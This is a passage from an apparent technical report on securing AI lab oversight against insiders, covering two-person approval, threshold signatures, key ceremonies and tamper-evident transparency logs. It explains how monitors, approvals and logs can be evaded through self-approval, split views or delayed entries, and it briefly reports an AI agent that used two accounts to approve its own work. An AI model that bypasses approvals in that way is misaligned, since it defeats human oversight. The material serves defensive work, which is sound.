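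The reviewing instance can still catch random slips, so it is worth running. But the lab should count the two instances as one party and also require a person's signature, at least for changes to oversight. A different model would help only if it makes different mistakes, and only to that extent. The deployment program also has to identify the person who made each signature, because an agent with two accounts can approve its own work, as one did in the open-source case in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

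### What the standards ask for, and what it costs

RAND defines five security levels according to the attackers that a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some rules on access and approval |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | A log of sensitive actions that nobody can edit; insiders not considered |
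| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two approvals for changes to sensitive code; several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware protection for monitoring logs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised physical access for everyone; no alternative way to recover keys |

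Two-person approval first appears at SL3, the level at which RAND starts to consider insiders. SL3 also limits access to the weights. At most 100 people may run their own code on them through an interface that restricts output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable.

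RAND's study is about stolen weights and leaves the integrity of the system out of scope, so a lab could follow it closely and still let one administrator raise the monitor's threshold. Weights are also easier to guard at a few central points because they are large files. A later RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress, notes that these are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Two-person approval can't control the part that engineers remember.

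The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in May 2026, turns SL5 into detailed requirements and does cover integrity. It adapts an existing US government catalogue of security controls. For operations on the weights, one of the two people must be a "custodian", the most heavily vetted of five staff categories. Vetting includes a long disclosure form for everyone and interviews for the top two categories. Custodians are rescreened every 13 months, and staff in the lowest category every 18 months. The standard uses two-person approval partly to compensate for the limits of this vetting, since private companies cannot investigate their staff as a government can.

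The draft has two gaps that matter for oversight. Each organisation decides which commands need two approvals, so a lab could leave the monitor's settings off its list. The draft also treats misaligned AI models as a distinct kind of insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to them. The control on two-person approval suggests rotating the duty to reduce collusion and considering the risk of delay when safety requires an immediate response.

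Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* argues that two-party control should apply to every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. An employee would ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. This stops an employee from getting access without anyone else knowing, but a coworker who grants two hours of access has not approved what the employee does in that time. To control changes to a monitor's threshold, the lab would still need signatures on each exact change.

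Anthropic wrote in that post that it was implementing two-party controls. In May 2025 it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among the protections it had introduced for its more capable models. That requirement covers far less than every system, and the employee whose agents later ran unmonitored on a sensitive cluster evidently did not need a second person's approval to start them. In April 2026 Anthropic applied a form of separation of duties at a higher level by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of management, the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers for its risk reports.

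The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that frontier companies are at roughly Security Level 3 (SL3), but it also describes an April 2026 breach in which unauthorised users reached an Anthropic model through access given to a contractor. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, states that current best practice does not reach SL5. The group wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

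The burden of two-person approval depends heavily on how much a lab applies it to. Anthropic considers two-party control affordable even for new labs without large resources. RAND warns that the security review it wants before sensitive actions may cause significant delays, and its experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Reviewing and signing a threshold change might take a second person an hour, but physical two-person control takes far more staff time. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present at all times in the hardened rooms that house protected systems. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two people in one such room around the clock would take more than eight full-time employees on 40-hour weeks, before holidays or illness.

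## Keys that no single person holds

The deployment program in the previous section checked two signatures against a list of reviewers, so anyone who controlled the list or the program could fake the second signature. Cryptography can instead build the requirement for several people into the key itself. Under a *k-of-n threshold*, *n* people each hold a share of one key, any *k* of them can use it together, and fewer than *k* cannot. The monitor then checks one signature against one public key, and an administrator who creates false accounts still lacks a share. *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, an overview by the US standards agency NIST, describes the aim as preventing any one operator from being a critical point of failure.

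### Splitting a secret

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the basic method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points fix a straight line but one point does not.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so 22 counts as 5. A *dealer* picks a random slope from 0 to 16, here 5, and takes the line whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret:

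*f*(*x*) = 7 + 5*x* (mod 17)

Holder 1 receives *f*(1) = 12. Holder 2 receives *f*(2) = 17, which counts as 0, and holder 3 receives *f*(3) = 22, which counts as 5.

If holders 1 and 3 pool their shares, they know that the line goes from 12 to 5 in two steps. The change is −7, which equals 10 modulo 17, so each step adds 5. Going back one step from 12 gives the secret, 7. A weighted sum of the shares gives the same answer, since 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. The weights 10 and 8 depend only on which holders take part, and threshold signing relies on this property.

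Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 12 at *x* = 1. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits that point with exactly one slope, such as 12 for a secret of 0 or 11 for a secret of 1. The dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down.

For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which three points determine. For a threshold of *k*, the curve has degree *k* − 1. Real systems replace 17 with a prime of about 76 digits.

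### Signing without rebuilding the key

Secret sharing protects a key only in storage. To sign something, the holders must combine their shares on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy the whole key. The dealer also knows the key from the start. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) says users must trust a dealer to generate good randomness, keep the secret values confidential, and delete them after handing out the shares. Nobody else can confirm the deletion, so the lab would have gained very little if the platform administrator dealt the shares.

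*Distributed key generation* removes the dealer by making every holder a dealer for part of the secret. In the example, holder 1 might pick the line 3 + 2*x*, holder 2 the line 9 + *x*, and holder 3 the line 12 + 2*x*. Each sends the others their points on that line, and each holder adds up the points for their own position. Holder 1 gets 5 + 10 + 14 = 29, which is 12 modulo 17. The three lines add up to 24 + 5*x*, which is 7 + 5*x* modulo 17, so the holders end up with the same shares as before, but this time nobody has ever known that the secret is 7. A dishonest holder could send points that do not lie on one line, so practical protocols require each holder to publish commitments that the others can check their points against.

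A *threshold signature* solves the other problem, protecting the key while it is in use. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, describe such schemes as carrying out an ordinary cryptographic algorithm without ever combining the private key in one place.

FROST does this for a common type called a Schnorr signature. An ordinary signer with private key *s* picks a fresh random number *r*, the nonce, and publishes a commitment to it. The signer hashes this commitment with the public key and the message to get a number *c*, the challenge, then publishes *z* = *r* + *c* × *s*. Anyone can check *z* using only public values, and the nonce keeps *z* from revealing the key. Because the formula uses only addition and multiplication, several holders can each compute a piece of it.

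FROST needs two rounds of messages. They pass through a *coordinator*, a program that holds no secrets.

1. Each participating holder *i* picks two nonces, *dᵢ* and *eᵢ*, and sends the coordinator public commitments to them.
2. The coordinator sends each holder the message and everyone's commitments. Each holder checks the message, computes the challenge *c*, and returns *zᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *ρᵢeᵢ* + *λᵢsᵢc*.

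Here *sᵢ* is the holder's share and *λᵢ* is its weight in the sum above. The coordinator adds the pieces to get *z*. If the challenge is 2, holder 1's last term is 10 × 12 × 2 = 240, which counts as 2, and holder 3's is 8 × 5 × 2 = 80, which counts as 12. They add up to 14, which is the challenge times the secret key, although neither holder has seen the key. Anyone who saw these terms on their own could calculate the shares, so each holder adds nonces to hide the terms.

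The remaining factor, *ρᵢ*, is a hash that depends on the message and the whole list of commitments. It ties each piece to one signing session, which blocks a forgery attack on earlier schemes of this kind. Holders must also never reuse a nonce, because doing so can expose the key.

The result can be an ordinary signature that existing software accepts, but such a signature doesn't show which holders took part. A lab that wants to hold signers to account needs a separate record, such as the individually signed approvals in the previous section.

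According to Connolly and colleagues, an attacker who controls the coordinator and *k* − 1 holders still cannot forge a signature. Blocking a signature is much easier, because any holder chosen for a session can ruin it by sending a malformed piece or none at all. The coordinator can check each piece against that holder's public key and, if one is bad, start again with a different holder, but it needs another way to detect a holder who sends nothing.

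### Refreshing shares and removing a holder

A patient thief might steal one share this year and another next year. Brandão and Peralta call such a thief a *mobile* adversary and ask designers to discuss how their schemes could recover from one. A common defence is to refresh the shares while keeping the key. The holders jointly generate a random line that passes through 0 at *x* = 0, such as 3*x*, and add their points on it to their shares. In the example, 12, 0 and 5 become 15, 6 and 14. The new shares still give the secret 7, so the public key stays the same. But a thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one gets 11 instead of 7.

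A refresh can also remove a holder. Connolly and colleagues suggest excluding a misbehaving signer from future sessions, but that signer's share would still work with the shares of any holders willing to cooperate. If the other holders refresh their shares without the signer, the signer's old share no longer matches theirs.

Refreshing shares works only if enough holders delete their old ones. In a 2-of-3 scheme, two former holders who kept shares from the same period could still rebuild the key. After a suspected theft of *k* shares, the lab has to replace the key itself.

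### Opening sealed logs

With *threshold decryption*, a company can keep full transcripts of what its agents and users do without letting any one employee browse them. The logging system encrypts each transcript with a public key, so it needs no secret, and the matching private key exists only as shares. To open a transcript, *k* holders each compute a partial decryption from their own share, and a program combines the results without reassembling the key.

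The system would encrypt each transcript with a separate random key and encrypt that key with the threshold key. The holders could then decrypt one transcript for an investigation without exposing the rest.

Sealing protects only the confidentiality of a transcript. An administrator can still delete a sealed file, or copy the text before the logging system encrypts it. A monitor must also read what the agents do before the system seals the record, so an attacker who compromises the monitor's operator can read it too.

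### How ready the technology is

Connolly and colleagues published FROST as RFC 9591, an informational document in a series of internet specifications, not a formal standard. Like other Schnorr signatures, FROST signatures would be insecure against a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. The same weakness is more urgent in the encryption that protects sealed transcripts, because an attacker can copy encrypted files now and open them once such a computer exists, whereas a lab can replace a signing key before then. Brandão and Peralta note that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature and public-key encryption standards by 2035, except perhaps in combination with newer ones.

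NIST opened its threshold call in January 2026 to collect specifications, working code and test results for schemes of this kind. NIST lists 26, 10 and 24 preview papers from three rounds, including FROST and several threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. The last preview talks took place on 13 October, and complete submissions were originally due by 19 October, but on 20 November NIST's page still showed no confirmed deadline. The first NIST report was due around 2027 and may recommend further steps, so an official threshold standard is probably not coming soon.

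NIST's call requires designers to prove their schemes secure against key holders who actively cheat. But if an attacker chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running, NIST requires only a technical argument, because proofs are hard to obtain. This gap matters for insider threats because a briber could watch who signs before choosing whom to bribe.

### What a threshold key can control

An AI lab could require a threshold key for at least four actions. Its servers would load a model only if the release key had signed the hash of its weights. The monitor would reject any configuration file without a threshold signature. A threshold key would also sign the audit log's *checkpoints*, which are summaries of the log's whole contents at one moment. People cannot sign a checkpoint every few minutes, so machines under different administrators would hold the key shares, and each would verify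 that the log had only grown before signing. (Independent witnesses who sign separately can do a similar job, as the next section explains.) Reading sealed transcripts would require the threshold decryption described above.

All four work only if something enforces the rule. An administrator who cannot forge a signature might replace the public key stored in the monitor, or copy the weights to a server that doesn't check signatures. The monitor should therefore accept a new public key only if it is signed with the old private key, and the administrator should not be able to change the program that enforces this. The weights need separate protection against copying.

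Like any digital signature, a threshold signature can be valid even if the file it signs contains false information. If the evaluation lead has inflated a safety score, five holders can sign the release in good faith. A later section also describes cases in which thieves met thresholds by deceiving holders or by capturing several keys that one party controlled.

Connolly and colleagues recommend that holders check what they sign, so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". Before signing a release, a holder could recompute the hash of the weights and read the scores directly from the evaluation system, using a device that the release team does not manage. Even then, the holders could all agree on a release that turns out to be a mistake, because a threshold only fixes how many people must agree.

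### Choosing k and n

Raising *k* makes a key harder to misuse and easier to block. Suppose each holder is independently compromised with probability *p*. The chance that at least *k* of *n* are compromised is

Σ (from *j* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders from *n*. With *p* = 5% and a 2-of-3 rule, there are three ways for exactly two holders to be compromised, with a total probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.7125%. Adding the 0.0125% chance that all three are compromised gives about 0.73%.

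The same formula gives the chance of a blocked key. A *k*-of-*n* key is blocked when at least *n* − *k* + 1 holders are unavailable. If each holder is also unavailable with probability 5%, the common choices compare as follows:

| Rule | Chance that enough holders are compromised to misuse the key | Chance that too many are unavailable to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
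| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 14% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

The 3-of-3 rule is very hard to misuse, but it fails about one time in seven when somebody needs it. The 3-of-5 rule is about forty times better than a single holder in both columns, but it requires finding five suitable people.

A compromised holder can also refuse to sign, so the two columns are not independent. The threshold *k* must be at least *f* + 1 so that *f* compromised holders cannot sign by themselves, and at most *n* − *f* so that they cannot block the honest holders. Together these limits require *n* to be at least 2*f* + 1, so tolerating one compromised holder takes three people and tolerating two takes five.

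Refreshing shares makes a key harder to steal. If the 5% is a yearly risk that someone steals a given holder's share, the risk per quarter is about 1.3%. With a refresh every quarter, a thief needs two shares from the same quarter to use a 2-of-3 key, and the yearly chance of success falls from 0.73% to about 0.19%. Refreshing doesn't help against a disloyal holder, who receives a new share each time.

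The calculation assumes that holders fail independently, but in a company they may not. If one administrator maintains all five holders' laptops, they may be able to take all five shares. Even a 1% chance of one event that compromises everyone raises the risk for 3-of-5 from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and adding holders exposed to the same event would barely reduce it.

Who holds the shares matters as much as how many there are. Under a 4-of-6 rule with three holders inside the company and three outside, neither side can sign alone. Either side can also block a signature by refusing to take part, and any rule that requires both sides has this effect.

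### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, has relied on shared control of an important key for more than a decade. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that devices can detect forged entries. *Inside the Room*, a post by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, explains that a key-signing key at the top of the chain signs a zone-signing key, which signs the data in the root zone, the top level of DNS.

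ICANN's staff use the top key at formal ceremonies. According to *Key Signing Ceremonies*, a page by IANA, the ICANN function that runs them, they usually take place four times a year, and each typically approves the zone-signing keys for three months. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists the participants as including staff from ICANN and the internet company Verisign, outside auditors, and independent experts called Trusted Community Representatives. Verisign prepares the file of keys to be signed a month or two beforehand and sends it to IANA, so the organisation that requests the signature doesn't run the ceremony.

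IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in El Segundo, California. The agenda was to sign the keys for the year's last quarter and destroy two old *hardware security modules*, tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without releasing it. IANA broadcast the event live, posted audit footage and reserved the next day as a backup.

Unlike a FROST key, the root key exists whole inside such a module. Physical barriers, a script and required attendees control its use. Viewers can check that the participants followed the script but cannot see what happens inside the module.

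Even a well-rehearsed key ceremony rarely goes exactly to plan. In *DNS Root Key Signing*, published by LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, a community representative recalls the first ceremony in their two years in the role that had no exceptions to the script. An AI lab should therefore expect deviations and record them. If its rules treated every small slip as an emergency, staff would soon learn to ignore alarms or hide mistakes.

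Requiring people to travel can also delay key changes. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, the operators replaced the top key in October 2018 and planned to replace it every three years, but the pandemic forced remote attendance in 2021 and disrupted that plan. A schedule presented at DNS-OARC, a forum for DNS operators, has the next key start signing on 11 October 2026, eight years after the previous change.

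A lab could copy the division between a rarely used key and an everyday one. Holders of a threshold key might meet each quarter to authorise a short-lived everyday key for signing log checkpoints. A thief who stole the everyday key could use it only until it expired, but during that quarter whoever controlled it could sign a false checkpoint alone. This arrangement suits routine signatures that others can check afterwards, but is poorly suited to model releases, where one bad signature may do lasting harm.

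### An election with no result

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not count the votes in its 2025 election because one of its three trustees irretrievably lost a private key. IACR (2025) was filling seven posts using Helios, an online voting system whose results voters can verify cryptographically. Each trustee held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. The association had chosen a 3-of-3 rule, which required all three to take part, so that no two could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes. It described the loss of the key as an honest mistake. *When your security is too secure*, a mailing-list post, reproduces the association's statement.

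Nobody could work around the lost key, because the system was working as designed. The association held the election again from 21 November to 20 December. The journalist Turner reports that it also adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures for trustees, and that the trustee who had lost the key resigned and was replaced.

With the 5% figures above, the new rule cuts the chance of a blocked count from 14% to 0.73%. It also raises, from 0.0125% to 0.73%, the chance that enough trustees are compromised to read the votes. This seems a sensible trade for an election that members can verify, but any two trustees can now break ballot secrecy. The old rule let any trustee block the count. A trustee who wanted the vote held again could have claimed to have lost a key, and the others would have struggled to disprove it.

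These were experts in this technology, and their own field had published a warning about it. In June 2024, IACR (2024) carried the abstract of a paper arguing that using election trustees is more challenging than it might seem. The paper's example was a mathematical flaw that made one of the only published methods for trustees to together generate an election's threshold key insecure. The 2025 failure was much simpler. A rehearsal with real key files shortly before the vote closed might have revealed it, though too late to recover the key.

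The association lost about a month. A lab that lost the key to its sealed transcripts would lose the evidence permanently, because nobody can rerun last year's agent activity. Losing a signing key is less serious, since the lab can install a new public key if it has planned a secure way to do so. A lab might therefore require four of five shares to release a model, where a delay is tolerable, and three of five to open transcripts. It should also have every holder test their share regularly, so that a missing share is discovered while enough working ones remain to replace it.

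## Public logs that their own operator cannot rewrite unseen

A threshold key would stop the imaginary lab's platform administrator from deleting an audit log entry and re-signing the log without the other key holders, but they still need a way to tell that an entry has disappeared. They can use a *transparency log*, an append-only list whose operator can prove, with about a kilobyte of data, that nobody has removed or rewritten an earlier entry. The log makes tampering detectable but doesn't prevent it, since the administrator can still wipe the disks.

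### Hash chains

The simplest tamper-evident log is a *hash chain*. Each link is a hash of the new record together with the previous link:

*Y*ⱼ = hash(*Y*ⱼ₋₁, record *j*)

If the administrator edits the third of a thousand records, the third link and every link after it change. A computer can recalculate those links almost instantly, so the chain reveals the edit only if someone else has kept a copy of one of the original links, such as the thousandth, to compare.

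Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, later developed into *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), added a secret key that keeps changing. The logging machine first shares a key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to compute an authentication code for each link, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds the noon key and can compute every later key, but cannot reverse the hash to get the morning's keys. The trusted machine will therefore detect any edit to the morning's entries when it checks them.

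From noon onwards, the intruder controls what the machine writes. The method also can't prevent deletion, only detect it. Prevention requires a physical medium such as a write-once disk or a printout, and Schneier and Kelsey mention an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Another weakness for AI oversight is that the machine must be uncompromised at the start. An administrator who ran the log server from its first day could have copied the first key and could forge everything.

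*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) treats the log's operator as untrusted. Auditors challenge the operator to prove that a particular record is in the log and that the current log extends the one it showed earlier. A hash chain can support both proofs, but they grow with the log. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one randomly chosen event is present might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took three kilobytes with the tree that Crosby and Wallach designed.

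### An eight-entry tree

Their design builds on the *Merkle tree*, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains. Certificate Transparency, the largest system of public logs, uses essentially the same tree. It records the certificates with which websites prove their identity to browsers. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree in RFC 9162, which replaced the original specification, RFC 6962. With eight entries it looks like this:

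```
                     root
               /              \
          H1-4                  H5-8
         /    \                /    \
      H12      H34          H56      H78
     /  \     /  \         /  \     /  \
    H1   H2  H3   H4      H5   H6  H7   H8
```

H1 is the hash of the first entry, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 together, and so on up to the root. Before hashing, the standard puts one byte in front of single entries and a different byte in front of pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

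Suppose the fourth entry records that the agent monitor's alert threshold rose from 70 to 85. The safety team has that record and the root, and wants proof that the record is in the log. The operator sends an *inclusion proof* of three hashes: H3, H12 and H5-8. The team then does four things:

1. It hashes the record to get H4.
2. It hashes H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. It hashes H12 with H34 to get H1-4.
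4. It hashes H1-4 with H5-8 and compares the result with the root.

A match proves that the record is the fourth entry. To fake a match with a different record, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the team kept the root from when the log had six entries. That root was the hash of H1-4 and H56. The operator now sends H1-4, H56 and H78, and the team checks them in three steps:

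1. It hashes H1-4 with H56 and compares the result with the old root.
2. It hashes H56 with H78 to get H5-8.
3. It hashes H1-4 with H5-8 and compares the result with the new root.

If both comparisons succeed, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If the administrator had rewritten the fourth entry in the meantime, the new tree would have a different H1-4, so no single value could pass both comparisons.

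Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log with a billion entries, an inclusion proof needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, and a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes. To check the log, the safety team only has to store the latest checkpoint, which contains the log's size and root hash with the operator's signature, not the log itself.

### Split views

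These proofs compare a log with its own past. They do not show that everyone is looking at the same log.

Suppose the lab's monitor accepts new settings only with an inclusion proof. The administrator could still create a *split view* by keeping two logs whose first three entries match. The fourth entry raises the threshold to 99 in the log for the monitor but records a routine update in the log for the safety team. Entries are only ever added to each log, and every proof is valid.

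The log's signature does not prevent the administrator from showing different versions of the log to different people, because the administrator can sign both sets of checkpoints with the same key. Two signed checkpoints of the same size with different roots would prove cheating, but someone has to compare them, and the administrator decides who sees which. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, point out that a thief who steals the log's key can do the same to chosen victims without the legitimate operator knowing.

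Certificate Transparency has this gap. Laurie and colleagues concluded that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and left the remedy to others. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the system still had no working check for split views more than a decade after the first logs opened. Researchers had proposed "gossip" protocols, in which readers compare the checkpoints they have seen, but nobody had standardised or deployed them. Browsers instead typically require each certificate to appear in two logs. The certificate's issuer chooses those logs from an approved list, so a dishonest issuer could choose two dishonest logs.

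### Witnesses

With *witness cosigning*, the comparison happens before anyone relies on a checkpoint. The log's operator sends each new checkpoint to a group of independent witnesses, and readers ignore any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. Readers can check those signatures offline, so the method works even if an attacker controls their network. An attacker who has stolen the log's key must either corrupt many witnesses or show the false checkpoint to honest ones and risk exposure.

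Syta and colleagues built CoSi to show that this could work at a large scale. It collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into one signature of roughly 100 bytes. Adding CoSi to an existing Certificate Transparency log server took a 315-line change.

Most projects since then, including Sigsum, a log that records every use of a signing key, have used a handful of witnesses and a simpler procedure. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from the community project C2SP, describes what a witness does. The log sends the witness a new checkpoint, a consistency proof and the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed. The witness verifies the log's signature, compares the size with its own record and checks the proof. It then saves the new checkpoint and returns a signature with the current time. If a check fails, the witness must not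 sign, and it may keep the request as evidence of misconduct.

A witness needs to store only one checkpoint per log, so a small server can handle many logs. But it has to compare each new checkpoint with the stored one and save it in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could make it replace a newer checkpoint with an older one and lose its record of the entries in between.

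Witnesses don't judge what the entries contain, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains. They would sign a checkpoint covering a disastrous change to the monitor's settings as readily as any other. Niels Möller, who works on Sigsum, says a cosignature gives a reader evidence that the log has published an item in a way that is hard to "un-publish". Someone other than the witnesses still has to find the item and object to it.

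### How many witnesses must sign

Let *n* be the number of witnesses, *f* the number who are compromised and *q* the number of signatures that readers demand. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting views, because the other fails its consistency check. A compromised witness may sign both. Together, the two views can collect at most

(*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f*

signatures, and they need 2*q*. A split view is therefore impossible if *q* is greater than (*n* + *f*)/2.

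If two of seven witnesses are compromised, *q* must be greater than 4.5, so readers should require five signatures. A dishonest log does best by showing one view to three honest witnesses and a second view to the other two. The compromised witnesses sign both, so the first view gets five signatures and the second gets four, which readers reject.

Compromised witnesses can also refuse to sign. If two of the seven refuse, five remain, which is just enough. Surviving both attacks takes at least 3*f* + 1 witnesses. A threshold key needed only 2*f* + 1 holders because the danger there was that compromised holders might sign by themselves. Here the log's operator can also trick honest witnesses into signing different views. The checkpoint key in the previous section therefore needs a 4-of-5 rule, because under a 3-of-5 rule one compromised holder could join two honest holders to sign one view and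 the other two to sign another.

Möller worked through the same problem for Sigsum and found that four is the smallest group that can tolerate a dishonest witness. Some common rules do worse than they appear to:

| Signatures required | Compromised witnesses tolerated without a split view | Unavailable witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 of 8 | 1 | 3 |
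| 8 of 15 | 0 | 7 |
| 11 of 15 | 6 | 4 |

Requiring a bare majority of an odd number of witnesses gives no protection if the log and one witness are both compromised. Sigsum's developers nevertheless discussed an 8-of-15 rule for the ArmoredWitness, a small open-source device that volunteers around the world can plug in. Möller thought this a reasonable start. He argued that the easiest attack on the devices was probably through their software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one. transparency.dev also notes that a single team is responsible for the whole network and calls for more independent operators. Because the formula counts independent parties, 15 devices that accept updates from one team may amount to one witness.

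### What a compromised log operator can still do

Witnesses stop the operator from rewriting the log, but they do not force it to accept entries. If the operator refuses the entry for a new threshold, a monitor that fails closed will keep its old settings, so the operator can block a change but cannot make one secretly. The lab could make blocking harder by letting the monitor accept proofs from either of two logs under different operators, but the safety team would then have to watch both.

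Delay in adding entries is more dangerous. To avoid holding up new certificates, a Certificate Transparency log returns a signed promise to include each one within a fixed period, and browsers accept the promise. A dishonest operator can break it, and Kong and colleagues note that Chrome checks only a small proportion of these promises. Sigsum issues no promises, only proofs for entries already in the log. An AI lab should do the same, because a change to its monitor can wait a few seconds.

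An operator can also keep a log's watchers out of date. Sigsum (2021) describes a log that keeps returning an old checkpoint to watchers, or moves them forward very slowly, while a victim accepts a malicious entry from a newer checkpoint. Everything the watchers see is genuine, so nobody can prove misconduct afterwards. Timestamps on witnesses' signatures limit this attack. With a large enough quorum, a watcher who rejects any checkpoint that witnesses have not signed within the past hour can be at most about an hour behind. As of April 2026, the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still listed the question of how watchers should obtain checkpoints as unfinished.

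Finally, if an agent acts and nobody submits a record to the log, every proof will still be valid. The next section covers this problem.

### Log watchers

A *log watcher* reads a log's entries and looks for ones that should not be there. Certificate Transparency depends on watchers to notice wrongly issued certificates, because it does not block them. The system grew out of a 2011 break-in at the Dutch certificate issuer DigiNotar, where attackers used the company's keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Browsers trusted many such issuers, any of which could vouch for any website.

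In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian issuer, had issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up website names. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the first certificate dated from February 2024, more than 18 months earlier. Fina had entered the certificates in public logs. It revoked some within minutes, but three were still valid when Cloudflare found out, and the oldest of those was more than three months old. Fina said the certificates came from internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

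Few companies were better placed than Cloudflare to notice the certificates, since it runs Certificate Transparency logs and sells a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. Cloudflare listed three failures of its own: its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, it had not built good enough filters for the huge number of certificates it legitimately obtains, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because those certificates triggered too many. Outsiders found the certificates. Cloudflare's staff misjudged the first two reports sent to them and acted only on a third, posted to a public mailing list.

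The logs worked here, but Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require certificates to be logged, while most software that uses 1.1.1.1 does not. If Fina had left these certificates out of the logs, any of that software that trusted Fina would still have accepted them.

A lab would face the same problem of noise if it logged every change its agents made. The safety team could keep its own list of approved changes and have a program raise an alert for any log entry that doesn't match one. The team could also test the alert by occasionally planting an unauthorised entry. The program should also raise an alert when a checkpoint is missing, because a compromised operator would try to prevent alerts.

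### Systems in use and a proposed successor

WhatsApp shows how an outsider can check a log without seeing private data. It keeps a directory that links each phone number to the key that encrypts messages for its owner. If the directory gave a sender a false key, whoever held the matching private key could read the messages. WhatsApp therefore publishes a sequence of commitments to the directory, and an outside auditor, Cloudflare, verifies that the versions are unique and consecutive before signing them. *Auditing Key Transparency*, by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, says the auditor also checks that each version follows correctly from the last, without seeing names, phone numbers or keys.

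Galicer and colleagues, who work for the two companies, describe operating problems caused by ordinary faults. When the log failed to publish new versions, a backlog built up, and the proofs grew to six times their usual size and exceeded the auditor's planned capacity. They report that neither company has been corrupt so far, but with only one auditor, a compromise of both would be enough to create a split view. They attribute the shortage of other auditors to the technique's novelty, the variety of incompatible designs and the resources needed to check such a large log. Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* documentation was still current in October 2026.

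Sigstore, an open-source project, runs a public log of software signatures called Rekor. Several of the largest collections of open-source software have adopted Sigstore's tools, according to its *Cosign v3 is now available*. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log that takes a few seconds to respond because it adds entries in batches. The developers considered the wait worthwhile for stronger security, but they released the new log without witnesses, which they promised "soon". Until a log has witnesses, its readers depend on its operator to show everyone the same entries.

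*CTng*, proposed by Kong and colleagues, would have the watchers of Certificate Transparency compare what each log had shown them and sign an agreed version with a threshold key. Browsers would accept only certificates that the signed version covers. The prototype, with 32 watchers of which up to eight could be faulty, handled more certificates than the world now issues. The design needs only 2*f* + 1 watchers, fewer than the 3*f* + 1 witnesses above, but it has to assume that messages between honest watchers arrive within a known time. Because the watchers exchange messages, an honest one can discover that a log has shown others something different. CTng remains a research prototype, and deploying it would require browser makers, certificate issuers and log operators to cooperate.

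### What an AI lab could log

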